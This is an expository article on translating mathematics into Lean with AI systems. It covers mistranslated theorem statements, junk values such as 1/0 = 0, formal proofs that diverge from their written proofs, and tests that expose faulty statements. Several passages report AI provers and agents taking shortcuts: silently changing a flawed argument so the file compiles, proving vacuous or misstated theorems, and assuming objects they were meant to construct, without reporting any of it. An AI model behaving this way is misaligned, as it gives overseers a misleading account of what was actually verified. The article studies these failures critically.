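Tao thought the fault was probably his. Copilot's version had compiled and "looked" right, and he had not reviewed it carefully enough. He approved a correction that repaired the statement and removed AlphaProof's proof, and opened a new task for the inequality the project actually needed. He called the episode a minor speed bump and still thought the tools saved time overall. But in his view, human formalisers might have noticed that the lemma was suspiciously easy or oddly stated, whereas an AI prover may just prove it.

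He also pointed out that the project would have found the error eventually. The inequality was a lemma, and somebody would have tried to use it in a later proof. That proof needs a bound involving n^(3/2), but the lemma gives one involving n, and Lean won't accept one in place of the other. The later proof would therefore expose the error, provided the project's final theorems are stated correctly in Lean.

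This protection depends on a correct statement at the end of the chain, and the correction may take a while. If Copilot had translated the next lemma with the same rounded exponent, the two statements would have fitted together, and the mismatch would have appeared only further along. When the translated statement is the final result, as with an open problem or a benchmark question, nobody has to apply it to anything, so this check never happens.

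### Three Erdős problems

Such final results became common in late 2025, when people began using AI provers on the many open problems that Paul Erdős posed. Boris Alexeev described his work on them in a December 2025 guest post on Buzzard's blog. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues summarise it, he used ChatGPT to explain known proofs and Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, to write them in Lean. He formalised solutions to about ten problems this way with little human help. The work also exposed several faulty statements.

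Problem 124 asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of a few given bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, with each power of each base used at most once. The problem requires the sum of 1/(d − 1) over all bases d to be at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, it is ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1.

Aristotle proved a version in which every base may also contribute its zeroth power, 1. For these bases, the available powers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By Brown's criterion, sums of numbers from such a list reach every whole number if each entry x is at most 1 more than the sum of all the entries before it. For each base d, let d^j be the first power not listed before x, so that d^j is at least x. The powers of d listed before x add up to (d^j − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1, as required.

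The harder version excludes 1 and requires that the bases have no common factor. For bases 3, 4 and 7, its list starts 3, 4, 7, 9, and the argument fails at the first entry because 3 is greater than 1.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalisation, because Aristotle's proof relied on a weaker wording than Erdős intended. Erdős's own papers also contributed to the problem. He stated it in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them, so even a faithful translation of either version would have been too easy to prove. Nguyễn (2025) shared the news on the Lean community's forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and asked whether it was a big deal. Buzzard replied within the hour that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was correct before everyone got too excited. He had not read it carefully but thought there was again some issue with Google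 DeepMind's formal version.

**Problem 480** is a clear case of a hidden division by zero. It concerns an infinite sequence of numbers x₁, x₂, … between 0 and 1, and asks whether infinitely many pairs m, n satisfy

|x_(m+n) − x_m| ≤ 1/(√5·n).

Here n is the distance between two positions in the sequence and appears in the denominator, so it must not be zero. The formal statement required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. With n = 0, the left side is |x_m − x_m| = 0, and the right side is 1/0, which is also 0 in Lean. Every nonzero m therefore gives a valid pair, so any sequence has infinitely many. A reader who checked only that the statement had a "nonzero" hypothesis would have missed the error.

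Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis. It asks for the largest set of whole numbers from 1 to N that does not contain k + 1 numbers with no common factor greater than 1 between any two of them. The multiples of the first k primes form such a set, and Erdős conjectured that no other is larger. It is easy to leave out the condition that N must be at least as large as the kth prime. Without it, N = 1 and k = 1 give a counterexample, because the set {1} qualifies and has one member, while there are no multiples of 2 up to 1. The conjecture is false even with the condition, but the known counterexample, which Ahlswede and Khachatrian published in 1994, has k = 212 and took substantial work to find. An AI system that refuted the defective version with N = 1 and k = 1 would be right that the conjecture is false, but it would not have disproved the correctly stated version.

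Ammanamanchi and colleagues draw an encouraging conclusion from these cases, that AI provers are good at exposing faulty statements. This is compatible with Tao's warning, because after the prover finds the trivial proof, a person still has to look at it and ask why it is so short.

### Names for the errors

Wang and colleagues sort translation errors into 28 types, which they developed by reviewing about 2,000 faulty translations by hand. Peng and colleagues have a shorter list. The table shows where hidden conditions fall in both lists. The percentages are shares of the 52,521 planted errors left in Wang and colleagues' dataset after checking.

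| Error | Wang and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Division that rounds down, as in 1/2 = 0 | Truncation error, under 4.5% | Type error |
| Subtraction that stops at 0, as in 3 − 5 = 0 | Truncation error, included above | Not listed |
| Wrong or missing condition that a variable is positive | Positivity constraint error, 7.24% | Premise translation error |
| Missing assumption, such as b ≠ 0 | Missing premise, 13.79% | Premise translation error |

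Missing premises are the most common error type in the dataset, but these percentages do not show how often translators make each error. Claude Sonnet 4 planted the errors on request, wherever a type seemed applicable, and almost any theorem has a premise to delete. A truncation error requires a statement that involves dividing or subtracting whole numbers. Truncation is not among the ten most frequent types, so its share must be below the 4.42% of the tenth.

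Peng and colleagues analysed 2,000 incorrect translations and found that type errors and syntax errors were the most frequent. This doesn't show how common rounding is, because their "type error" category includes both divisions that silently round to 0 and type mismatches that fail to compile in Lean. Only the rounding errors can remain in a finished theorem.

Neither list includes an error type for an unstated choice of branch. Wang and colleagues would probably classify a wrong logarithm as "function confusion", along with writing sine for cosine. Nobody seems to have counted how often translators use the principal branch when the text means another one.

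### How often translations are unfaithful

Several groups have measured the overall rate of unfaithful statements, of whatever type. In the table, human experts judged every statement.

| Statements | Translator | Sample | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level problems, one attempt | Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 50 problems | 62% |
| The same, repeated until the statement compiled | Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 50 problems | 46% |
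| The same, repeated until an AI critic also approved | Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 50 problems | 16% |
| Lean Workbook, a machine-translated collection | Various AI models | 50 entries | 16% |
| miniF2F and ProofNet, two standard benchmarks | Mostly people | 859 statements | About a third |
| Textbook theorems | The M2F system | Every theorem set for proof | None needed editing |

The first four rows come from Peng and colleagues' work of July 2025. The translator is small, with seven billion parameters, as its name indicates. Some of the failures in the first row were statements that did not compile. The second row is more informative because it includes only statements that compiled, and nearly half of them were still wrong. With only 50 problems, either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

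The critic's impressive improvement doesn't carry over evenly to other material. Peng and colleagues used the same method to build a collection of 285,957 statements. When people checked samples from each source, accuracy ranged from 69% to 100%. It was 73% for the largest source, an online forum for competition problems that supplied about 70% of the collection. If that sample was representative, more than 50,000 statements from the forum alone are unfaithful.

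Unfaithful translations may be tolerable for training a prover. Trying to prove a mistranslated statement wastes effort if the statement is false, but proving a true one is still valid practice. If someone claims that an AI system has solved a particular problem, however, an unfaithful translation of that problem invalidates the claim.

The fifth row shows that people are not a perfect standard. According to *Fyan* (2026), a paper on checking translations, the ConsistencyCheck dataset contains experts' verdicts on 859 statements. Of these, 488 come from miniF2F, which consists of school and olympiad problems, and 371 come from ProofNet, which consists of undergraduate problems. Wang and colleagues report that the faithful statements outnumber the unfaithful ones by roughly two to one. They also complain that the experts did not apply the same criteria to every kind of error.

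Deciding how closely a formal statement must match the written problem is difficult. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the benchmark's formal and written statements by hand and published repaired versions. One mismatch they found involves a choice of square root. The second and fourth terms of a geometric sequence are 2 and 6, and the contest question asks which of five numbers is a possible first term. The ratio r satisfies r² = 3, so r is √3 or −√3, and the first term is 2/√3 or −2/√3. Only the negative value was among the options. The formal statement instead asked for a proof that the first term is one of the two values. Both versions are correct and provable, but Ospanov and colleagues still count them as a mismatch because they ask for different things. An auditor checking only for false or trivial statements would have accepted the formal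 version.

They repaired it in two ways. One version of the benchmark simplifies the written question to match the formal one, and the other keeps the multiple-choice question and formalises that. Herald, a specialised AI translator, and o4-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, both handled the simplified question, but only o4-mini managed the multiple-choice version. A single problem proves little about the two models, though the difference is unsurprising.

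The last row of the table is the best result so far for a recent system. *M2F* reports that an expert compared every textbook theorem used as a proof target with the source passage, and that none needed a change in the current version. This is a much better record than the small translators of 2025 had. However, the system's own developers arranged the audit, and it covered textbook theorems, not olympiad problems. The comparison was also made "under standard informal conventions". That is a sensible way to judge whether two texts have the same meaning, but a reader following those conventions can take 3/2 in an exponent to mean three halves when Lean rounds it down to 1.

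Apparently nobody has published a comparison of small translators and the frontier models of late 2026 that uses the same problems, judges and standard. Frontier models very likely translate far better than a seven-billion-parameter model from 2025, given how much they have improved at other mathematical tasks. It is unknown how often they still drop a condition such as n ≠ 0 from research-level statements, where Mathlib may lack the needed definitions and few people can judge the translation.

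## When the formal proof is not the written proof

Even if a formal statement matches the written theorem, its formal proof may not follow the written proof. Lean's kernel accepts any valid proof of the statement and does not compare it with the written one. An AI system that gets stuck on a flawed step can look for a different proof. If it finds one, the theorem passes the check and the flaw stays in the article.

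### A correct proof from an incorrect one

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with a school-level theorem that if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 for every real x ≥ −1. In their deliberately wrong proof, −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is supposedly nonnegative because both factors are.

The roots are right but their multiplicities are swapped. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the wrong factorisation gives −1, while p(0) = 1. The last step is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

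They gave this argument to GPT-6 Astra Ultra, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct proof with the right multiplicities. A proof of that kind looks like this:

```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by
    ring
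  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring`, which proves identities by ordinary algebra, would fail on the written factorisation because that identity is false. A translator that kept to the text would get stuck at this line and have to report the problem. But one that only needs a file that compiles can swap the exponents and carry on, and Lean's acceptance of the file doesn't reveal the change.

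The same thing can happen with a choice of branch. For example, a written proof that the square of √(xy) is xy whenever xy ≥ 0 might split √(xy) into √x·√y and square each root. The split gives the wrong sign when x and y are both negative, but squaring hides the error. Mathlib's `Real.sq_sqrt` proves the claim directly, requiring only xy ≥ 0 and never splitting the root. The theorem is true and checked, but the written proof would be a howler in Maxwell's sense, and a reader who learns the splitting rule from it can go on to prove that 1 = −1.

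Sometimes the written and formal proofs are both correct but different. Bastounis and colleagues also asked the chatbot for a Lean version of a proof that tr(A²) ≥ 0 for a real symmetric matrix A, where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, so that tr(A²) becomes the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The chatbot skipped the change of basis, wrote tr(A²) as the sum of all products a_ij·a_ji, and used the symmetry a_ji = a_ij to turn each product into a square. This is arguably the better proof, but checking it doesn't show whether the written one changed basis correctly.

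The formal proof can differ from the written one because the test for success is whether Lean accepts the formal proof. In the usual procedure, as Bastounis and colleagues describe it, the AI system drafts a formal proof with the written one as a guide, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Repairing an error and replacing a sound argument both count as success. If the written proof is wrong, the procedure rewards the system for departing from it. The mathematician in de Moura's example, whose formal proof failed at n = 3, added a footnote to his paper, but this procedure doesn't require the AI system to report such a correction.

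### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether their solutions can "blow up", with the speed becoming infinite at some point. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that they can, and published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. Cook (2026) reports in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the Lean proof took 17 hours to produce.

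The theorem concerns a fluid under a specially constructed external force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official problem allows such a force, but most specialists had wanted an answer without one. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told him that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem is not. That complaint is about which theorem deserves attention, so it would apply no matter how the proof had been checked.

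Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. The first concerns the equation Nφ = F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. N is the derivative in the direction (√2 − 1, 1), and the task is to recover φ from F. Writing both functions as sums of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), turns this into division. Each coefficient of φ is the matching coefficient of F divided by

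2πi·((√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂).

Because √2 is irrational, this divisor is zero only when k₁ and k₂ are both 0. The lemma deals with that case by requiring F and φ to have average zero.

The divisor can still be very small, which makes φ rougher than F. The paper's lemma states that m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control m derivatives of φ:

‖φ‖ with m derivatives ≤ C·‖F‖ with m + 4 derivatives.

If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the coefficients of F shrink at least as fast as |k|^(−m−4). Taking m derivatives of φ raises the exponent by m, and the division raises it by at most one more. The resulting terms shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)⁻³, so their sum over all k is finite in two dimensions.

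The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5 derivatives of F. Its proof uses m + 1 powers for the derivatives and the division, then applies a general lemma that needs four more. The Lean estimate is weaker because it assumes more about F to reach the same conclusion. The calculation above supports the written estimate, but Lean did not check that estimate.

The second mismatch is larger. To prove that a certain solution is unique, the paper takes the difference w between two solutions and shows that it must be zero. One step bounds a pressure term inside a ball of radius R. In the paper, the bound depends on R and on a quantity B that measures the size of w in and around the ball:

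(C/R)·[(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)].

The Lean version also depends on A, which measures the gradient of w:

C·[(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)].

The paper's inequality bounds B in terms of A, but eliminating A would require an inequality in the other direction. So neither bound follows directly from the other.

The two proofs also use different arguments. The paper relies on a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, in a version that measures functions by the 3/2 power of their size. The Lean proof instead uses an easier version for squares, together with an inequality that brings in the gradient, which is where A comes from. The Lean proof therefore doesn't check whether the paper applied the published theorem correctly. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time, while the paper's bound holds at almost every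 time.

Bastounis and colleagues state in a disclaimer that they do not claim OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They also accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue that checking the Lean proof does not replace peer review of the paper, and their examples support this. But two mismatched estimates are not enough to support their opening claim that such a check "may offer no confidence" in the written argument. If the theorem were false, the written proof would have to be wrong, so knowing that the theorem is true rules out one way for the proof to fail. Where the Lean proof follows the paper, checking it also tests the paper's steps. Two examples, chosen because the proofs disagree there, cannot show how much of the 166 pages the Lean proof follows.

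OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalizations "of the results presented in" the two papers, one on Navier–Stokes and one on the related Euler equations. A result can be formalized without its original argument, so this description does not guarantee that the code follows the written proofs, though readers may assume it does. Bastounis and colleagues expect substantial mismatches in the Euler proof too, but they had made only preliminary checks of it.

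They found that GPT-6 Astra Ultra could point out both mismatches, each in a little over three minutes. The prompts specified the lemma or bound to check and the suspected problem, so this was not a blind test. Confirming its answers by hand was slow and delicate. Still, three minutes per lemma is short enough that a publisher could run the same comparison on every lemma in a paper before releasing it.

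An alternative is to translate the finished Lean proof back into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody must then check that the translation matches both the Lean proof and the original article. If the translation replaces the original article, only the check against the Lean proof is needed.

### A definition that may define nothing

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. It starts from an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients, each in a variable n and other unknowns. For one of these polynomials, the textbook defines N as the least natural number n for which no natural-number values of the other unknowns make the polynomial zero. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

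The algebra is trivial, but the definition has a tacit assumption, namely that such an n exists. Here is a simplified form of their Lean example, for the equation x + y − n = 0:

```lean
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)

theorem square_r : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

Lean does not produce a runnable program for a definition marked `noncomputable`. `sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or the junk value 0 if the set is empty. This set is empty because x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation. So n₀ is 0, r is 1, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that the textbook does not validly define.

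Bastounis and colleagues define a trustworthy translator as one that translates the remark when N exists and refuses when it doesn't. They prove that no program can do this for every polynomial with at least nine further unknowns. This holds even if the program can use a machine that solves the halting problem, which means determining whether any given computer program ever stops.

Suppose we had such a machine, which could decide whether any ordinary program stops. For any particular n, a program can try all possible values of the unknowns and stop if it finds a solution, so the machine can determine whether the equation has one. Testing n = 0, 1, 2 and so on will find N if it exists. But if every n has a solution, the search runs forever, and the machine cannot detect this because it works only on ordinary programs and the search uses the machine itself. A classical result on polynomial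 equations shows that no cleverer method helps in general. For any computer program, there is a polynomial with nine unknowns whose equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. Deciding whether N exists then means deciding whether the program runs forever on some input, which is known to be harder than the halting problem.

The more often a definition alternates between "for every" and "there exists", the harder the question becomes, with no upper limit. This is what Bastounis and colleagues mean when they call faithful translation harder than any computational problem.

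The theorem is about a translator that must answer correctly for every possible text. It gives no estimate of how often translators fail on real articles, where definitions rarely depend on arbitrary polynomial equations. It also applies to human translators if they use a method that a computer could follow. A translator can avoid the decision by stating the existence of N as a separate claim and leaving the proof as `sorry`, so that Lean keeps reporting the gap until somebody fills it. A careful editor would similarly ask the textbook's author for a proof that N exists.

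The theorem does not explain the cubic or the Navier–Stokes mismatches either, because their formulas are well defined and the translator changed the argument for other reasons. Those failures seem to have more to do with what people ask translators to do.

### Asking for the discrepancies

In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalise a hundred-page published proof in quantum complexity theory. The proof concerns a test in which a referee questions two players who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. It shows that if the players usually pass, their answers must come close to the values of a single polynomial. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean, and the main proof took 63 days.

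When an agent found a possible mismatch between the paper and the Lean code, it had to file a note with the paper's claim, the obstacle and a proposed correction. Human supervisors then decided whether to correct the paper or the code. The project produced 25 such notes.

Two of the changes corrected conditions in the published theorem. The paper required k ≥ md, where k is a sampling parameter, m is the number of variables and d is a bound on the polynomial's degree. A later step needs k ≥ 400md, and Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to a typographical error. The printed condition also allows k = 0 when d = 0, so the formal theorem adds 0 < k. Neither correction changed the conclusion, but an agent working only to make the file compile could have made both without reporting them.

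The agents tried shortcuts. One lemma in the paper needs certain projections close to a given measurement and on the same space. An early Lean version allowed a trivial projection on an unrelated one-dimensional space, so it compiled but was useless for the next step. An early version of another lemma assumed the existence of an object it was supposed to construct. At the end of April, the code contained a single `sorry` placeholder, in the main theorem, while 114 of the 283 target results still had unsettled statements, proofs or dependencies. When reviewers restored the paper's statements, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten, so the code temporarily looked less complete even though it matched the paper more closely.

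This kind of supervision takes a lot of work. The review record contains 21,651 comments and reports from people and automated reviewers, and 55% of them deal with the mathematics or its agreement with the paper. The project also kept a map linking each claim in the paper to its Lean version, so a reader who doubts a lemma can look up what Lean checked.

### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems. A day later it withdrew three of them, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used.

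A Lean proof that followed the same calculation would almost certainly have caught the error, because a wrong sign makes an identity false and `ring` does not prove false identities. If the AI system had been free to change the argument, it might have found a correct one and left the wrong sign in the paper. Formalization would have protected the two dependent papers better, because they needed the faulty construction itself, and in Lean they could have relied only on the properties somebody had proved for it.

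The withdrawals are weak evidence that papers without Lean code are less reliable, because all the withdrawals go back to a single error and more than half of the papers had no Lean code anyway. OpenAI had itself warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release.

The published figures for how much of the release has Lean code differ because they measure different things. About 42% of the 372 problems (roughly 156) have a complete Lean proof. By Buzzard's count on Xena, around 45% of the 722 papers (about 325) and 290 theorems come with some Lean code. The catalogue marks Lean code by family (a group of papers on one problem), so one Lean theorem may count for several papers, which probably explains the gap between 290 and 325.

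For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality. Its main Lean theorem is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive. Another mathematician, posting as theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that it released the papers while some formalisations were unfinished.

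That leaves about 250 theorems, roughly one for every three papers, whose Lean code states the main result. Even for these, Lean's acceptance is evidence that the theorem is true, but not necessarily that the paper's own argument is correct.

### Which errors turn up in written proofs

People still need to check the written argument in a paper, and they make mistakes too. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 reports on an earlier OpenAI collection of ten results, announced in August 2026. The reports contain no confirmed error in any main result, but they vary in depth, and one reviewer found parts of a geometry proof too compressed to check.

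One reviewer seemed to find a reversed condition in a proof about quantum games. The paper's formula used the probability of failing a round, written as the symbol for success with a bar over it. The software that extracted the PDF's text dropped the bar, so the reviewer saw the probability of success and could construct a counterexample. The objection was sound, but only for the altered formula. Sienicki and Sienicki, who took part in the review, withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

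Missing conditions are fairly common in papers written by people. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated 50 theorems from *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, into Lean by hand. Later checks with AI models showed that seven of the 50 papers (14%) had left out an assumption without which the theorem as stated was false. Most of these assumptions were trivial, the kind a specialist supplies without noticing. The team had also made mistakes in 11 of its translations.

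Lu and colleagues sort the corrections to their published proof into three main groups:

- **Error bounds.** Several estimates contained wrong arithmetic or misused an earlier result. In one, the paper replaced one measurement with another and kept the same error, although the proposition it cited adds a further term.
- **Boundary cases.** The paper overlooked k = 0, and the case of a single variable needed separate treatment.
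- **Side conditions.** The factor of 400 was missing.

Neither division by zero nor a wrong choice of branch has its own category. Either would probably count as a boundary case or a side condition, depending on where the author left out the requirement.

Computer calculations do not remove the problem unless something checks them. *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (Zheng, 2026) examined a 2025 proof that relied on exact arithmetic in MATLAB and found 11 defects that affected the proof. The defects don't refute the theorem, but the published calculation does not prove it.

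These figures describe human-written mathematics and may not hold for AI systems. A model may be better than people at routine algebra but worse at noticing an empty case, or the reverse. For a proper comparison, experts would need to record every missing case, unstated condition and sign error in a random sample of AI-written proofs. Counting withdrawn papers isn't enough because it misses every error that nobody has found, including those that don't affect the theorem because a correct Lean proof establishes it.

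### Whether the written argument has to be right

For some purposes, the formal proof doesn't need to match the written one. A mathematician who uses the final theorem in another proof needs it to be true and correctly stated, and a Lean proof establishes its truth more reliably than most referees can. Formalisation is also much faster than it used to be. Cook calculates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the Navier–Stokes paper. He uses an old estimate of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even with a much smaller one, the total would far exceed the 17 hours OpenAI took.

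The opposing view is that proofs exist to be understood. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified but regards this as "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that mathematicians learn by trying to refute a claim. His example, borrowed from the writer David Bessis, is that a line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to imagine a third point soon sees why there can't be one. A Lean certificate settles the question without showing the reader why.

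Friedman's argument against relying on Lean alone also makes errors in the written proof more serious. If people learn from the article, they will learn something false when it is wrong, and may trust it because the theorem is true. The false factorisation of the cubic makes p negative everywhere between −1 and 1, which contradicts the theorem it is meant to prove. Bastounis and colleagues worry about the same effect on future AI systems, which train on the mathematical literature.

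The case is stronger when later papers reuse a proof's intermediate results, because those results are where a Lean proof may differ from the article it accompanies. Before Lu and colleagues formalised their test, researchers had relied on a similar one whose published analysis had a gap. The gap affected several later papers that depended on an intermediate result, including the original proof of MIP\* = RE, a major theorem about what such a referee can verify.

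The written argument has to be right if a reader wants to use more than the final theorem. Someone who needs the Navier–Stokes paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean code for it. They can use the weaker version with m + 5, or check the powers of |k| in the paper's short argument.

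## Tests that expose a wrong formal statement

Several tests can show that a formal statement does not mean what its writer intended. Some need only the formal statement, and a computer can run them on thousands of theorems with little compute. The rest need a language model or a person to compare the statement with the text it translates.

Boldt's reading of a/b = 0 gives a convenient statement to try them on:

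```lean
theorem num_zero (a b : ℚ) (h : a / b = 0) : a = 0 := by
  sorry
```

It is true on paper but false in Lean, because nothing rules out b = 0.

### Looking for missing side conditions

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a program that searches formal statements for operations that can return junk values. When it finds a/b, it tries to prove b ≠ 0 from the hypotheses. For a − b in the natural numbers it tries to prove b ≤ a, for a real √x, 0 ≤ x, and for the real logarithm of x, 0 < x. It uses three tactics: `assumption` looks for the condition among the hypotheses, `simp` simplifies the condition, and `omega` does linear arithmetic with whole numbers. If all three fail, the program issues a warning. Because it looks for a proof rather than particular wording, it also accepts a hypothesis such as 0 < b in place of b ≠ 0.

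The only hypothesis of `num_zero` is a/b = 0, which does not imply b ≠ 0, so the program warns about the division.

A warning does not always mean the statement is wrong, because the three tactics prove only about 60% of the conditions that do follow from a statement. They can fail, for example, when the condition is part of a variable's type, such as a type of positive real numbers. Some statements also need no condition, like "if a/b = 1, then a = b".

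This test is of little use for detecting an unstated choice of branch. Every nonzero complex number has a principal logarithm, so a statement can use the principal logarithm where the text means another branch without missing any condition.

Simple text patterns can find other defects. *Lean-GAP* (2026) lists eleven patterns for finding statements that compile but may have no content. One matches theorems whose conclusion is just `True`. Another matches problems whose answer appears as a free variable on one side of an "if and only if", which lets a prover choose the other side as the answer.

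### Searching for counterexamples

A counterexample search looks for values that satisfy the hypotheses but violate the conclusion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' program tries values in small ranges, such as the integers from −10 to 10. For `num_zero` it would find a = 1 and b = 0, which proves the formal statement false, whatever its writer meant.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, convert Lean equations into numerical calculations and compare the two sides at sampled points. They warn that sampling misses errors at isolated points, and a hidden division by zero is often one of these. A program that picks b at random from the real numbers will practically never pick 0. The program therefore has to include 0 on purpose and return 0 for 1/0, as Lean does, where Python would stop with an error.

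Branch errors are often easier to find this way. On the principal branch, log(z²) = 2 log z fails for every z with a negative real part, so a few random points are enough to expose the error. But log(1/z) = −log z fails only on the branch cut, the negative real axis, where a random complex number will not land. At z = −1, for example, the left side is πi and the right side is −πi.

A counterexample doesn't show who made the mistake. Mei and Douglas ran their numerical check on translations from *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of graduate-level problems. It flagged 41 statements that carried the label "correct", and expert review found a real defect in every one, usually in the source text. One problem claimed that a single constant C satisfies

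|1 − (f(0) + f′(0)z + … + f^(m)(0)z^m/m!)/f(0)| ≤ C|z|^(m+1)

for every m and every |z| ≤ 1. For f(z) = e^z and m = 1 this becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails near 0 for any C. The Lean version was a faithful translation of a false claim, and none of the language models that judged it objected.

### Checking whether the hypotheses can hold together

To test for a vacuous theorem, one keeps the hypotheses, replaces the conclusion with `False` and looks for a proof. A proof would show that the hypotheses contradict each other. The attempt fails for `num_zero`, but this is weak evidence that the hypotheses are consistent, because the prover may have missed a contradiction. It is better to find values that satisfy the hypotheses, such as a = 0 and b = 1 here.

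Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an easily made mistake in the formal statement of a competition problem. The problem concerns an infinite repeating string of letters whose shortest period is N. The translator expressed "shortest" by assuming that no number below N is a period. But in Mathlib 0 is a period of every string, since shifting by zero places changes nothing. The assumption therefore fails at 0, and an AI model used the contradiction to prove the theorem in a few lines. Assuming only that no positive number below N is a period fixes the statement.

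Other contradictions take real mathematics to find. Mei and Douglas's system translated into Lean a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral that have positive real and imaginary parts. The original text lists these zeros in order of absolute value, but the Lean statement assumed a list in order of real part. No such list exists, because there are zeros with arbitrarily small positive real part, so none can come first. All the language models that compared the Lean statement with the text accepted it.

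Mei and Douglas caught the error after the system had written a proof. They replaced the conclusion with a meaningless one and reran the proof. It still compiled, so it did not depend on the conclusion, most likely because it derived a contradiction from the hypotheses. This test requires a finished proof.

### Trying to prove the negation

A prover can also work on the opposite of a statement. The negation of "every a and b satisfy P" is that some pair fails, and for `num_zero` Lean accepts this proof:

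```lean
theorem not_num_zero : ¬ ∀ a b : ℚ, a / b = 0 → a = 0 := by
  intro h
  have h1 : (1 : ℚ) = 0 := h 1 0 (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h1
```

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∀ means "for all". The proof assumes the claim, names it h, applies it to 1 and 0, and gets the false equation 1 = 0.

*FaithformBench* (2026) gives a prover both the statement and its negation, and records the result as proved, refuted or inconclusive. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tries to prove the negation when the search for a proof stalls, which is sensible because a stalled search can mean that the statement is false. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on statistical learning theory, an AI agent kept failing to prove three statements and proposed ever larger changes to its proofs. All three statements were false. Several rounds of self-review had missed this, and a person found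 it by constructing counterexamples.

A prover can refute claims about functions or infinite sets that testing small numbers cannot, but it cannot refute a theorem that is vacuous or too easy. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a useful variant for problems with a single answer, in which two different answers are substituted and the prover tries to prove both. If both proofs succeed, the formal statement cannot be faithful.

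### Repairing the statement

The missing condition in `num_zero` is b ≠ 0. With it, the theorem has a short proof:

```lean
theorem num_zero_fixed (a b : ℚ) (hb : b ≠ 0)
    (h : a / b = 0) : a = 0 :=
  (div_eq_zero_iff.mp h).resolve_right hb
```

`div_eq_zero_iff` gives a = 0 or b = 0, and `hb` rules out b = 0. The table shows the results of the four tests on the original statement, this repair and three bad repairs.

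| Added hypothesis | Warning about a/b | Counterexample | Hypotheses can all hold | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | a = 1, b = 0 | Yes | Provable |
| b ≠ 0 | No | None | Yes | Not provable |
| a ≠ 0 | Yes | a = 1, b = 0 | Yes | Provable |
| a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0 | No | None | No | Not provable |
| b > 0 | No | None | Yes | Not provable |

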